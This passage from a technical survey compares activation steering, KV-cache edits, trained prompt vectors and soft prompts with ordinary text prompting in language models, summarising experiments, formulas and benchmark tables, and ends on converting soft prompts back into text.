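Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values, $\Delta k$ is the difference between the two tokens' keys, and $\delta k$ is the change steering makes to the key. The error also can't exceed $D$. In the example, moving from query 1 to query 2 gives a bound of 3 × (2 × 0.69 + 1.10) / 4, or about 1.86. The actual error is 0.2, so the bound can be quite loose.

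Longer added texts are harder to match because each added token brings another key difference, and the change in the query has to be at right angles to all of them. With 128-entry keys, an added text of 127 tokens can use up every dimension, so that the match is guaranteed only at the query it was built for. Steering more tokens causes the same problem, since each steered token also has its own key.

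Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using 100 examples. The model's attention includes normalisation and position encoding, which the theorem leaves out. The errors still grew with distance from the matching set and tended to be larger with more added or steered tokens.

### From one head to a whole model

All the heads in a layer use the same residual stream, so one steering vector has to suit all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where no single vector can. The first head takes a token's value from the first entry of the token's vector and its key from the second entry. The second head does the reverse.

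In their example, the old token and the added one are both (−1, −1), and an untouched token is (0, 0). With the added token, both heads output about −0.42. Without it, changing the old token to (−0.85, 0) gives the right output in the first head but 0 in the second. Both outputs are negative only if both entries are negative. But each entry is the token's value in one head and its key in the other, so lowering it reduces the attention the token gets in the other head. The lowest output both heads can reach together is about −0.28.

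Heads don't always have to match one by one. The layer multiplies their outputs by another matrix and adds the results, so an error in one head can cancel an error in another.

The next obstacle is depth. An altered token changes the output of its layer, which changes the queries, keys and values that the theorem holds fixed in later layers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that a different vector in each layer might produce a match in every layer, but they don't prove it.

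The theorem also holds in only one direction. It shows that a steering vector can imitate an added token, but no token can imitate some steering vectors. Suppose that in some head, every text the model can read gives values between −5 and 5. The head's output is a weighted average of values, so no text can take it above 5. A steering vector can take it above 5 by giving one token a value of 8 and most of the attention.

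An edited cache can imitate text fairly well across a whole model when the edit has more freedom than a single vector allows. In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced the cache of a long text with a much shorter one. For each head, they chose keys and values that approximately reproduced the original text's output and total attention weight on a sample of queries. They worked through the layers in order, taking each layer's queries from a model whose earlier layers already used the short cache. This accounted for the changes between layers that Zhu and Zhu's theorem leaves out.

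On some datasets, Zweiger and colleagues made the cache 50 times shorter with little loss in answer quality. A shorter cache of ordinary keys can't match the original exactly for every query. When the query is zero, every key has a weight of 1, so 100 keys can't have the same total weight as 5,000. The researchers therefore gave each key an extra number that multiplies its weight, which a steering vector can't do.

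### Steering one token or five

Zhu and Zhu also tested whether a brief intervention is enough to control what a model writes. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector, not a trained prefix, at the last prompt token and sometimes at the next few tokens. The one-token version is prompt-position steering, while the five-token version also steers during generation, for the first four tokens of the answer.

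They used four models from the Qwen and OLMo families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, solving a maths problem with the final answer in a box, and solving one with the final answer as plain text. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, or with the accuracy of the maths answers. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score.

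Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control of full-sequence steering and damaged general ability less. Steering five tokens usually gave more control than steering one but preserved less ability. In some cases, full-sequence steering gave the most control.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to full-sequence steering. The strengths available for ordinary steering vectors were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so the best strength for steering every token could easily lie between two of them.

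Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to put maths answers in boxes, which a plain instruction may not overcome. However, they tuned the steering on 50 examples, while the prompts were fixed and only a sentence or two long, such as "Respond politely and respectfully." A more carefully written prompt might have closed the gap.

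In the maths tasks, brief steering near the start also influences how the model writes its final line, which may come after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The altered cache may keep affecting each new token, or steering may change the first few words of the answer and the rest follows from those words. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model start with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. If the second explanation is right, a user might get the same effect by making the model start its answer with the right words. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

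The theorem gives only loose support for these results. Its vectors depend on the particular prompt and query, while the experiments used one fixed vector for each behaviour. For refusals in OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu found that the two kinds of vector pointed in somewhat similar directions, which they describe in the appendix as "partial directional alignment".

Steering one token may require much more strength than steering many. To have roughly the same effect on an attention head, the strength must be multiplied by the head's total attention on the many tokens divided by its attention on the one. If two tokens get 25% and 75% of the attention, steering only the first requires four times the strength of steering both. Models can remain usable at these higher strengths to some extent. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the highest usable strength for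 a Llama model was 80 at the last prompt token alone, compared with 5 at all prompt tokens.

### Training a vector for the prompt

Bao and colleagues train vectors for use only on the prompt, which they call prompt-only steering vectors (PrOSVs). The version in their main tests changes the activations at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Training adjusts the vector and its strength together, so nobody has to search for a good strength afterwards.

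In a chat model, the first two and last two tokens of the prompt can be formatting markers. A fixed prefix could then replace the steering of the first two, but not of the last two, which come after the user's query. In a preliminary test with ten concepts on Qwen2.5-32B, steering only the first four tokens scored 0.94, steering only the last four scored 1.08, and steering two at each end scored 1.16. So the steering that a fixed prefix could replace was not enough for the best result.

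Steering every prompt token, and stopping before the answer, brought the chosen concept into the answers most strongly in that test, but it reduced their overall quality.

The main comparison used AxBench, a benchmark that scores from 0 to 2 how well a model works a given concept into its answers. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's results on AxBench, two tests of general ability, and a test in which the user tells the model to avoid the concept. The steering vectors in the table were trained with a preference objective, which gave the best AxBench scores.

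| Method | AxBench | tinyGSM8K (maths) | tinyMMLU (knowledge) | Told to avoid the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 97.0% | 74.0% | – |
| Prompting | 1.060 | 93.4% | 63.8% | 0.125 |
| PrOSV | 1.102 | 79.2% | 59.2% | 0.775 |
| Full-sequence steering | 0.982 | 6.9% | 39.2% | 0.925 |
| Full-sequence, half strength | – | 77.6% | 62.1% | 0.141 |

PrOSV's lead over prompting on AxBench is small and doesn't hold for every model. PrOSV led by 0.803 to 0.698 on Gemma2-2B but trailed by 0.905 to 1.075 on Gemma2-9B. PrOSV beat the best full-sequence vector on all three models.

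The difference was much larger on maths problems. Qwen lost nearly all of its accuracy under full-sequence steering but kept most of it under PrOSV, and prompting reduced it least. Part of the loss comes from the scoring, because some steered models wrote a program that would compute the right answer but didn't state it, which Bao and colleagues marked wrong.

Halving the strength of full-sequence steering brought maths accuracy back to 77.6%, almost the same as with PrOSV, so steering every token wasn't the only cause of the collapse at full strength. But the weaker vector had little effect when the user asked the model to avoid the concept. It scored 0.141, against 0.775 for PrOSV, so PrOSV kept much more control for a similar loss of maths ability.

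The gap between PrOSV and prompting was largest in the same test. When the user's request told the model to leave the concept out, the prompt asking for the concept almost stopped working. The two methods did behave differently, but the prompts weren't written to resist such a request, and a prompt that told the model to ignore later instructions about the concept might have scored higher.

Four steered tokens can also have less influence in a long prompt. The AxBench prompts for Qwen averaged about 14 tokens, so PrOSV changed more than a quarter of the average prompt. On tinyGSM8K, where prompts contain about 1,000 tokens, PrOSV's steering score on Gemma2-9B was 0.581, compared with 0.746 for full-sequence steering and 1.333 for prompting. On Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV scored 1.077, higher than full-sequence steering at 0.903 but lower than prompting at 1.472.

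To see why PrOSV does less damage, Bao and colleagues looked at attention in one layer of Gemma2-2B, using one concept and one request. The attention patterns stayed close to normal with PrOSV, but some heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request under full-sequence steering. This fits the test results, though it is a single example.

Bao and colleagues also found that PrOSV and full-sequence vectors for the same concept point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25. They argue that one can't simply apply a full-sequence vector to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu, however, got good results by applying ordinary vectors to a single prompt token. The two findings may be compatible, because Zhu and Zhu chose a new strength for each duration and mostly steered broad behaviours such as refusal and politeness. AxBench requires specific content, which is harder to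 produce with a simple difference of averages.

### Editing the cache directly

The main experiments in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* used cache edits to make small models reason step by step. The steering vectors were the average difference in keys and values between prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answers.

Cache steering gave higher accuracy than adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt in 13 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models and four benchmarks. It was more accurate for all six models on a science test, but for only two of the six on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Most of the differences were a few percentage points or less. Cache steering also did better than steering the residual stream during generation in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

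The prompt and cache steering gave similar accuracy, but answers were longer with cache steering. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 156 tokens on average without intervention, 175 with the prompt and 297 with cache steering. The two methods might count as behaviourally equivalent if we measure only accuracy, but not if we also measure length.

Cache steering had a clearer advantage in one test of a larger model. On a selection of difficult maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.2% without help, 62.7% with the prompt and 73.6% with cache steering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 44.95% with either method. However, one short phrase poorly represents what a prompt could contain, and the vectors came from many worked examples that the prompt didn't include.

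Vectors made from differently written examples also changed the style of reasoning. In a model with 360 million parameters, 95% of answers followed a numbered step-by-step format when the researchers used the vector for it. Only 15% followed a less common format that labels each premise and inference. The researchers suggest that the model had seen little text in that format during training.

### Does steering the prompt go beyond text?

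Under state equivalence, steering only the prompt almost never acts like adding words. It does if the edit reproduces the cache of a real text, but a vector chosen for its effect on behaviour would do that only by coincidence.

Text is also unlikely to reproduce the steered model's outputs exactly, but even two ordinary prompts with the same meaning produce somewhat different outputs. It is still an open question whether some text can match the steered outputs to within a small error. Zhu and Zhu measured the outputs of attention heads, and the other experiments scored finished answers. None of them searched for the text that best reproduces a prompt-steered model's next-token probabilities. Someone could do this by steering a model with a trained PrOSV vector, recording its next-token probabilities over many queries, and searching for the one text that brings the unsteered model closest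 to them.

Under behavioural equivalence, no experiment here shows that steering the prompt can do something no text can. Prompting matched or beat steering on several ordinary tasks, and it preserved general ability better in Bao and colleagues' tests. Steering did better on refusals, plain-text answers and requests to leave a concept out, but in each case the researchers compared a trained or tuned vector with prompts they hadn't optimised for the same test.

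## How close do steering and prompting come in what the model says?

Many steering vectors have effects that no text prompt reproduces exactly, but we can write any text prompt as an activation intervention by recording how it changes the activations at every later token. A single fixed vector copies these changes poorly. More flexible steering methods copy them well enough to match or beat prompting on some tests of behaviour, though usually with more side effects.

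### What a prompt does to later tokens

Suppose a company puts "Answer politely." before a customer's query, and the model writes a polite reply. We can run the model on the same query and reply again without the instruction, and subtract the activations at each shared token $i$:

$$\Delta_i = h_i(\text{with the instruction}) - h_i(\text{without it})$$

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte treat $\Delta_i$ as the instruction's steering at that token. Adding these differences in one middle layer doesn't fully replace the instruction, because the later layers of the prompted model also attend to the words "Answer politely." But with the right additions in every layer, the two runs have the same states at every shared token.

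This saves no work, because the differences change with the query and the reply, so someone has to run the prompted model each time to get them. An ordinary steering vector could replace them only if they all had the same direction and size. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the sizes vary greatly. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic (to flatter users and agree with them), the prompt affected some tokens strongly and others barely at all. The effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery.

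For example, suppose a prompt shifts five tokens by 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 along some direction. The best constant shift is 2, which is wrong at every token and removes only 20% of the squared error. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), instead calculates a strength for each token from its own activations:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)$$

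Training determines $v$, $w$ and $b$. If $w \cdot h_i$ is 12 at the third token and 1 at the others, then $b = -2$ gives strengths of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, as required. One version of PSR steers in a single layer and another in every layer. Where possible, the training data include only answers in which the prompt worked, so steering can do better on average than the prompt it imitates.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how close the copies came. They divided the error in the activations by the size of the change that the prompt made, so no steering scores 1. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, applying PSR in every layer gave a lower error from layer 10 onwards than using a differently worded prompt for the same trait. This partly answers the question of closeness that Mishra and colleagues left open, although the steered states presumably still match no text exactly.

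Methods that steer in a single layer had errors above 1 in that layer, but below 1 in later layers. The later layers seem to shift part of the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have put it. This may explain why token-specific strengths matter less when a method steers in every layer. In tests of three personality traits, the researchers compared trait scores at the level of coherence that prompting gave:

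| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

### A prompt as a change of weights

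Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of a prompt as a temporary change to the model's weights. Attention brings information from the prompt to the current token, and the MLP then processes the result. Let $a$ be the attention output at that token without the prompt, $a'$ the output with it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. Leaving the prompt out and adding the following matrix to $W$ gives the same result:

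$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

This works because $\Delta W\,a = W(a' - a)$. The change $\Delta W$ has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Real transformers also carry the attention output past the MLP in the residual stream, so an exact match needs an added vector too. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to a steering vector.

The change required to match a prompt depends on the current token. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and suppose the prompt changes one token's attention output from (2, 0) to (2, 1) and another's from (4, 0) to (4, 1). Matching the prompt requires increasing the bottom-left entry of $W$ by 0.5 for the first token and 0.25 for the second. Adding the fixed vector (0, 1) would work for both tokens. But if the prompt changed the second output to (4, 2) instead, a fixed weight change of 0.5 would work for both,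 and no fixed vector would. In general, neither kind of fixed edit reproduces a prompt exactly.

Dherin and colleagues checked the formula in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other token positions and blocks but leaves language models to later work. The formula holds for any change in the attention output, helpful or not, so it doesn't explain why prompts work.

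### How AxBench compares them

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests what prompted and steered models write. It uses two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Steering methods could train on these examples. For prompting, a language model turned the concept's description into an instruction.

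The models then answered ten everyday requests per concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the requests and scored it on the other half. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the final score 0, as when a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge ignores the user's question.

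Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering vector, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. The same researchers introduced it and trained it both to detect a concept and to produce it. A simple difference of averages scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant.

Every AxBench concept starts as a description in words, so the benchmark can't test whether steering can produce behaviour that words don't describe. The comparison otherwise favoured steering, which had example answers to learn from and a strength chosen for each concept.

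### Later steering methods

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, a new way to train steering vectors. An earlier method kept the steered model close to the original one, but steering is often meant to produce answers that the original model would almost never give, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. RePS drops this restriction and gives extra weight to steered answers that are unlikely under the original model.

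In July 2025, Wu, in *On representation steering* (2025), still judged that steering lagged behind prompting on AxBench. HyperSteer, a network that generates steering vectors from a description of the concept, had already scored slightly higher than prompting, and PSR in every layer later raised the lead. These scores are for layer 20 of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
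| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Sparse autoencoders also improved. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised training to choose and label the features. Their results came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which was lower than its score for prompting.

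PSR leads because it expresses the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains remain when more side effects are counted. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and averaged eleven measures of damage, including lost knowledge, worse maths, social bias and weaker resistance to harmful requests. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more damage on average. The average weights all eleven measures equally, and some methods did better than prompting on individual measures.

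On English requests to Gemma-2-2B, PSR in every layer raised the concept score more than prompting did (1.31 versus 0.96), but it also lowered relevance more (0.48 versus 0.11). When users wrote in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, prompting kept all of its overall gain, PSR kept 92% and HyperSteer kept 57%. With most steering methods, the concept still appeared about as clearly in these languages, but the answers became less relevant or less fluent.

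The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Yang and colleagues used a fixed template instead of instructions written by a language model, the gain in concept score fell from 0.96 to 0.77 and the loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.30. An experiment that compares a tuned vector with one plain sentence can therefore make steering look better than it is.

### Steering as a prior and examples as evidence

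Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that prompting and steering change behaviour in a common way. They describe a model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing a narcissist". Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a concept after seeing evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by how much better the concept explains the evidence than its opposite does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In this account, worked examples in the prompt add evidence, and steering changes the prior:

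$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ is the model's starting belief, $a$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on steering and examples respectively, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less.

If $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 50% without steering, because the square root of 16 cancels the −4. It needs nine examples at a steering strength of 1, four at a strength of 2, and none at a strength of 4. The formula also predicts sudden changes. With nine examples, increasing the strength from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

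Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model read up to 128 questions answered in character, then said yes or no to a new statement. The researchers fitted the four constants for each persona and predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona takes over.

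Within this range, a certain amount of steering has the same effect as a certain number of examples, so the two are behaviourally equivalent on these questions. But the formula describes averages over many questions, and two methods with the same average can differ on individual questions. It covers only choices between a concept and its opposite, and it fails at steering strengths beyond about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

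### Same behaviour, different states

Mishra and colleagues found that worked examples and steering both made a Llama model refuse less often, but with the examples, its internal states moved further from the steered ones. This is compatible with the formula because the formula predicts only the log-odds of an answer, and different internal states can give the same log-odds.

Bigelow and colleagues go further and describe "a common Bayesian mechanism", in which examples and steering both move the model's internal state towards the same concept. Accurate predictions of yes and no answers can't establish this, because different computations could produce the same answers.

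In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) directly tested what happens inside models. They gave a Qwen model ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model ten examples of translating English into Spanish. They also made a second version of each prompt, with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer showed the task. They tried to restore the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompts by changing activations at the last prompt token.

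As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt, in the chosen layer and every later one. The other interventions changed a single layer. The table shows how much of the reference effect each produced, measured by how far it raised the correct answer's log-probability above an alternative's:

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
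| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as large as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. So in these two cases, steering didn't work by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces in that layer. In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little effect or the wrong effect. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same size, including one made for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended vector.

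The natural activation may have failed because the information from the examples is spread out. In later layers, the last token can still attend to the shuffled examples, whose keys and values the intervention leaves unchanged. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so their result may not be typical. Their result doesn't contradict the PSR result, because they used averaged vectors at a single token, while PSR is trained to imitate a prompt's activations throughout the text.

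An edit can also change a value that the model then computes with. In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly. An averaged steering vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time in the first version, but most of the vector lay outside the directions that stored the state, a difference that a researcher might have missed by looking only at the answers.

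### What text does better

Text can state details that a general-purpose vector leaves out. IFEval, a test of instruction-following, includes requests such as writing an answer in exactly three sections. A vector trained on many such requests might represent "use sections", but it has no place for the number. Heyman and Vandeputte tested prompting and PSR on instructions about format, and measured the percentage of answers that complied:

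| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| PSR, every layer | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompting with PSR in one layer | 89.8% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

*Steer Like the LLM* reports that PSR in every layer beat prompting on three of the four models when instructions with details like the number of sections were left out. For some instructions, training barely brought PSR's activations closer to the prompt's, which suggests that a single direction per layer can't represent those instructions. According to a summary of the paper for general readers, the method handles single instructions but can't yet replace full system prompts. A company's system prompt may contain dozens of instructions with exceptions and conditions.

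Combining prompting with PSR in one layer worked better than either method alone on all four models, though it made the output somewhat less coherent. The prompt supplies the details, and steering makes the model more likely to follow them.

### What steering does better

Steering can be applied at any strength. A prompt writer can ask for "slightly" or "extremely" polite answers, or add more examples, but these adjustments are coarse and their effects are hard to predict. Yang and colleagues see control over strength as the main remaining advantage of steering, since steering can push a concept further than their prompts did. Side effects generally grow with the strength.

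Steering can also override a model's habits better than prompting can. Steering only the prompt had this advantage for plain-text maths answers and for concepts that the user had asked the model to avoid. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found a similar pattern with a vector added at every generated token. They start from a difference of averages and remove the directions in which other concepts vary more than the intended one. Prompting did better on AxBench in all three models, but steering did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma-2-9B scored 79.5 unaided, 71.9 with a prompt and 92.2 with steering. The researchers tuned the steering for each concept but used short, fixed instructions as prompts, so better prompts might narrow these gaps.

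The effect of steering may also last longer in a conversation than that of a prompt. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five AxBench concepts and counted the replies that were fluent and contained the concept. The share fell from 91% in the first turn to 71% in the last with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with their steering method. This fits the theory that a long text dilutes a prompt but not full-sequence steering. But most of the other steering methods did far worse than the system prompt, and the share for one that added a plain difference of averages fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself.

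## Can a soft prompt or steering vector be turned back into text?

A trained soft prompt or steering vector is a list of numbers that people can't interpret by reading. We might want to translate it into either of two kinds of text. A description explains what it does, for example "This makes the replies more polite." A replacement prompt has the same effect on the model, as "Answer politely" might.

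Describing a vector to a reader and reproducing its effect with a prompt can require different texts. "The replies sound like a hotel receptionist's" may describe a politeness vector well, but a model that reads this sentence before a customer's query may not imitate a receptionist. A string of nonsense may make the model polite, even though a reader couldn't learn from it what the vector does.

Descriptions and replacement prompts also need different tests. Researchers score a description by comparing it with something they already know about the vector, such as the task they trained it for. They score a replacement prompt by running the model with it and measuring the model's accuracy, output probabilities or activations.

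### Reading off the nearest tokens

The simplest way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each of its vectors with the token whose embedding is closest, usually the one with the highest dot product. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1). The vector (0.9, 0.2) has dot products of 0.9 and 0.2 with them, so it becomes "good". But (5, 4.9) also becomes "good", and so does every other vector whose first entry is larger than its second. The method ignores the other differences between these vectors, though the model may respond to them.

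Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how much a soft prompt can hide in this way. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, to do one task while staying close to an unrelated text $t$:

$$\text{loss}(p) = \text{task loss}(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $E(t)$ stands for the embeddings of the text, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training keeps the soft prompt near the text. They used 62 texts, 32 of which were instructions for other tasks and 30 of which were random sentences from a large corpus. For comparison, they trained soft prompts of the same length with $\gamma$ = 0. The last column of the table shows how well the words of the nearest tokens matched the chosen text.

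| Task | Accuracy, free training | Accuracy, held near unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews about as well as usual, but its nearest tokens were a line of computer code. Keeping a soft prompt near a correct statement of its task during training was no better than keeping it near unrelated text. Compared with training without this constraint, accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% with correct statements and 1.5% with unrelated texts.

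Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons. First, outside degenerate cases, each token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, so infinitely many soft prompts turn into the same text. Second, the layers above the input can turn small differences within a region into large differences in the output. The second reason fits their finding that the accuracy loss shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest.

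Khashabi and colleagues trained these soft prompts to have misleading nearest tokens, so their experiment shows that the nearest tokens can be almost anything, not that they always mislead. But the method also does badly on ordinary soft prompts. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that replacing a well-trained soft prompt with its nearest tokens greatly reduces its performance. These results don't rule out that some other text would work.

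### Choosing real tokens during training

Wen and colleagues search for text while training the soft prompt, instead of converting the prompt to text afterwards. At each step, their method, PEZ, finds the tokens nearest to the soft prompt, runs the model on those tokens, and calculates how they should change to reduce the loss. It then applies that change to the soft prompt, not to the tokens.

For example, suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1 on a line, and a search starting at 0 moves 0.2 towards 1 at each step. If it rounds to the nearest token after every step, it returns to 0 each time. PEZ keeps the unrounded positions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so it switches to the token at 1 on the third step.

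Wen and colleagues compared the resulting text with soft prompts on GPT-2 Large. In the table, "template only" means the model saw only the fixed wording around each example.

| Task | Template only | Text found by PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| News topics, 2 training examples per class | 58.3% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| News topics, 4 training examples per class | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

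The text achieved 58%, 76% and 73% of the soft prompt's gain over the template. However, Wen and colleagues trained the text and the soft prompts separately for the same task, rather than translating one into the other. The two may also make mistakes on different reviews.

Text has the advantage of working in other models. The film-review prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a larger model from Meta, from 58.7% to 72.4%. A soft prompt can't move between these models because their embeddings differ. Some of the text prompts contained clues to how they worked, such as "Brian blog" for classifying news, but many made no sense.

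Image generators allow a different solution. *EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover a prompt from a picture made with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion's text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that guide image generation. *EDITOR* searches among these output vectors, whereas PEZ searches among the vectors that enter the encoder.

Their method starts with an ordinary caption of the target picture and runs it through the encoder. It then adjusts the encoder's output until the program draws something close to that picture. A separate model, which Li and colleagues trained on pairs of texts and encoder outputs, turns the adjusted output into text. This model proposes a text, compares its encoding with the adjusted output, and revises the text several times.

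The final text's encoding had a cosine similarity of 0.737 to the target, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.167 for nearest-token projection. The trained decoder's output is also much easier to read, because it always writes whole sentences of the kind it saw in training. But a similarity of 0.737 still leaves a considerable difference, and the problem is easier than the one for chat models. The image program encodes a single prompt once, while a steering vector has to work alongside many different queries and answers.

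### Matching the output probabilities

Accuracy on a task is a loose standard. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for prompts that match another prompt's output probabilities. They let the model write 100 answers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ to an original prompt $p^*$, and searched for the prompt that makes these answers most probable:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

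This is the same as minimising an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' output distributions, because the original prompt's probabilities stay fixed during the search.

They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from research on attacking chat models. For each position in the prompt, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most. These estimates are rough because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is usually a large one. GCG therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

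The results were mostly gibberish mixed with a few relevant words, which is why Melamed and colleagues call them "evil twins". For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, given the same 100 answers, guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, the model's answers to the original prompt were on average about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original, and 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess. These factors apply to whole answers, so for a 200-token answer, a divergence of 4.4 is only 0.022 per token.

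When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a better match than the guess for about 92 of 100 prompts, but the match wasn't always close. For "I started eating healthier", the divergence fell from 41.8 to only 23.9. Penalising unnatural text made the results more readable but generally less accurate.

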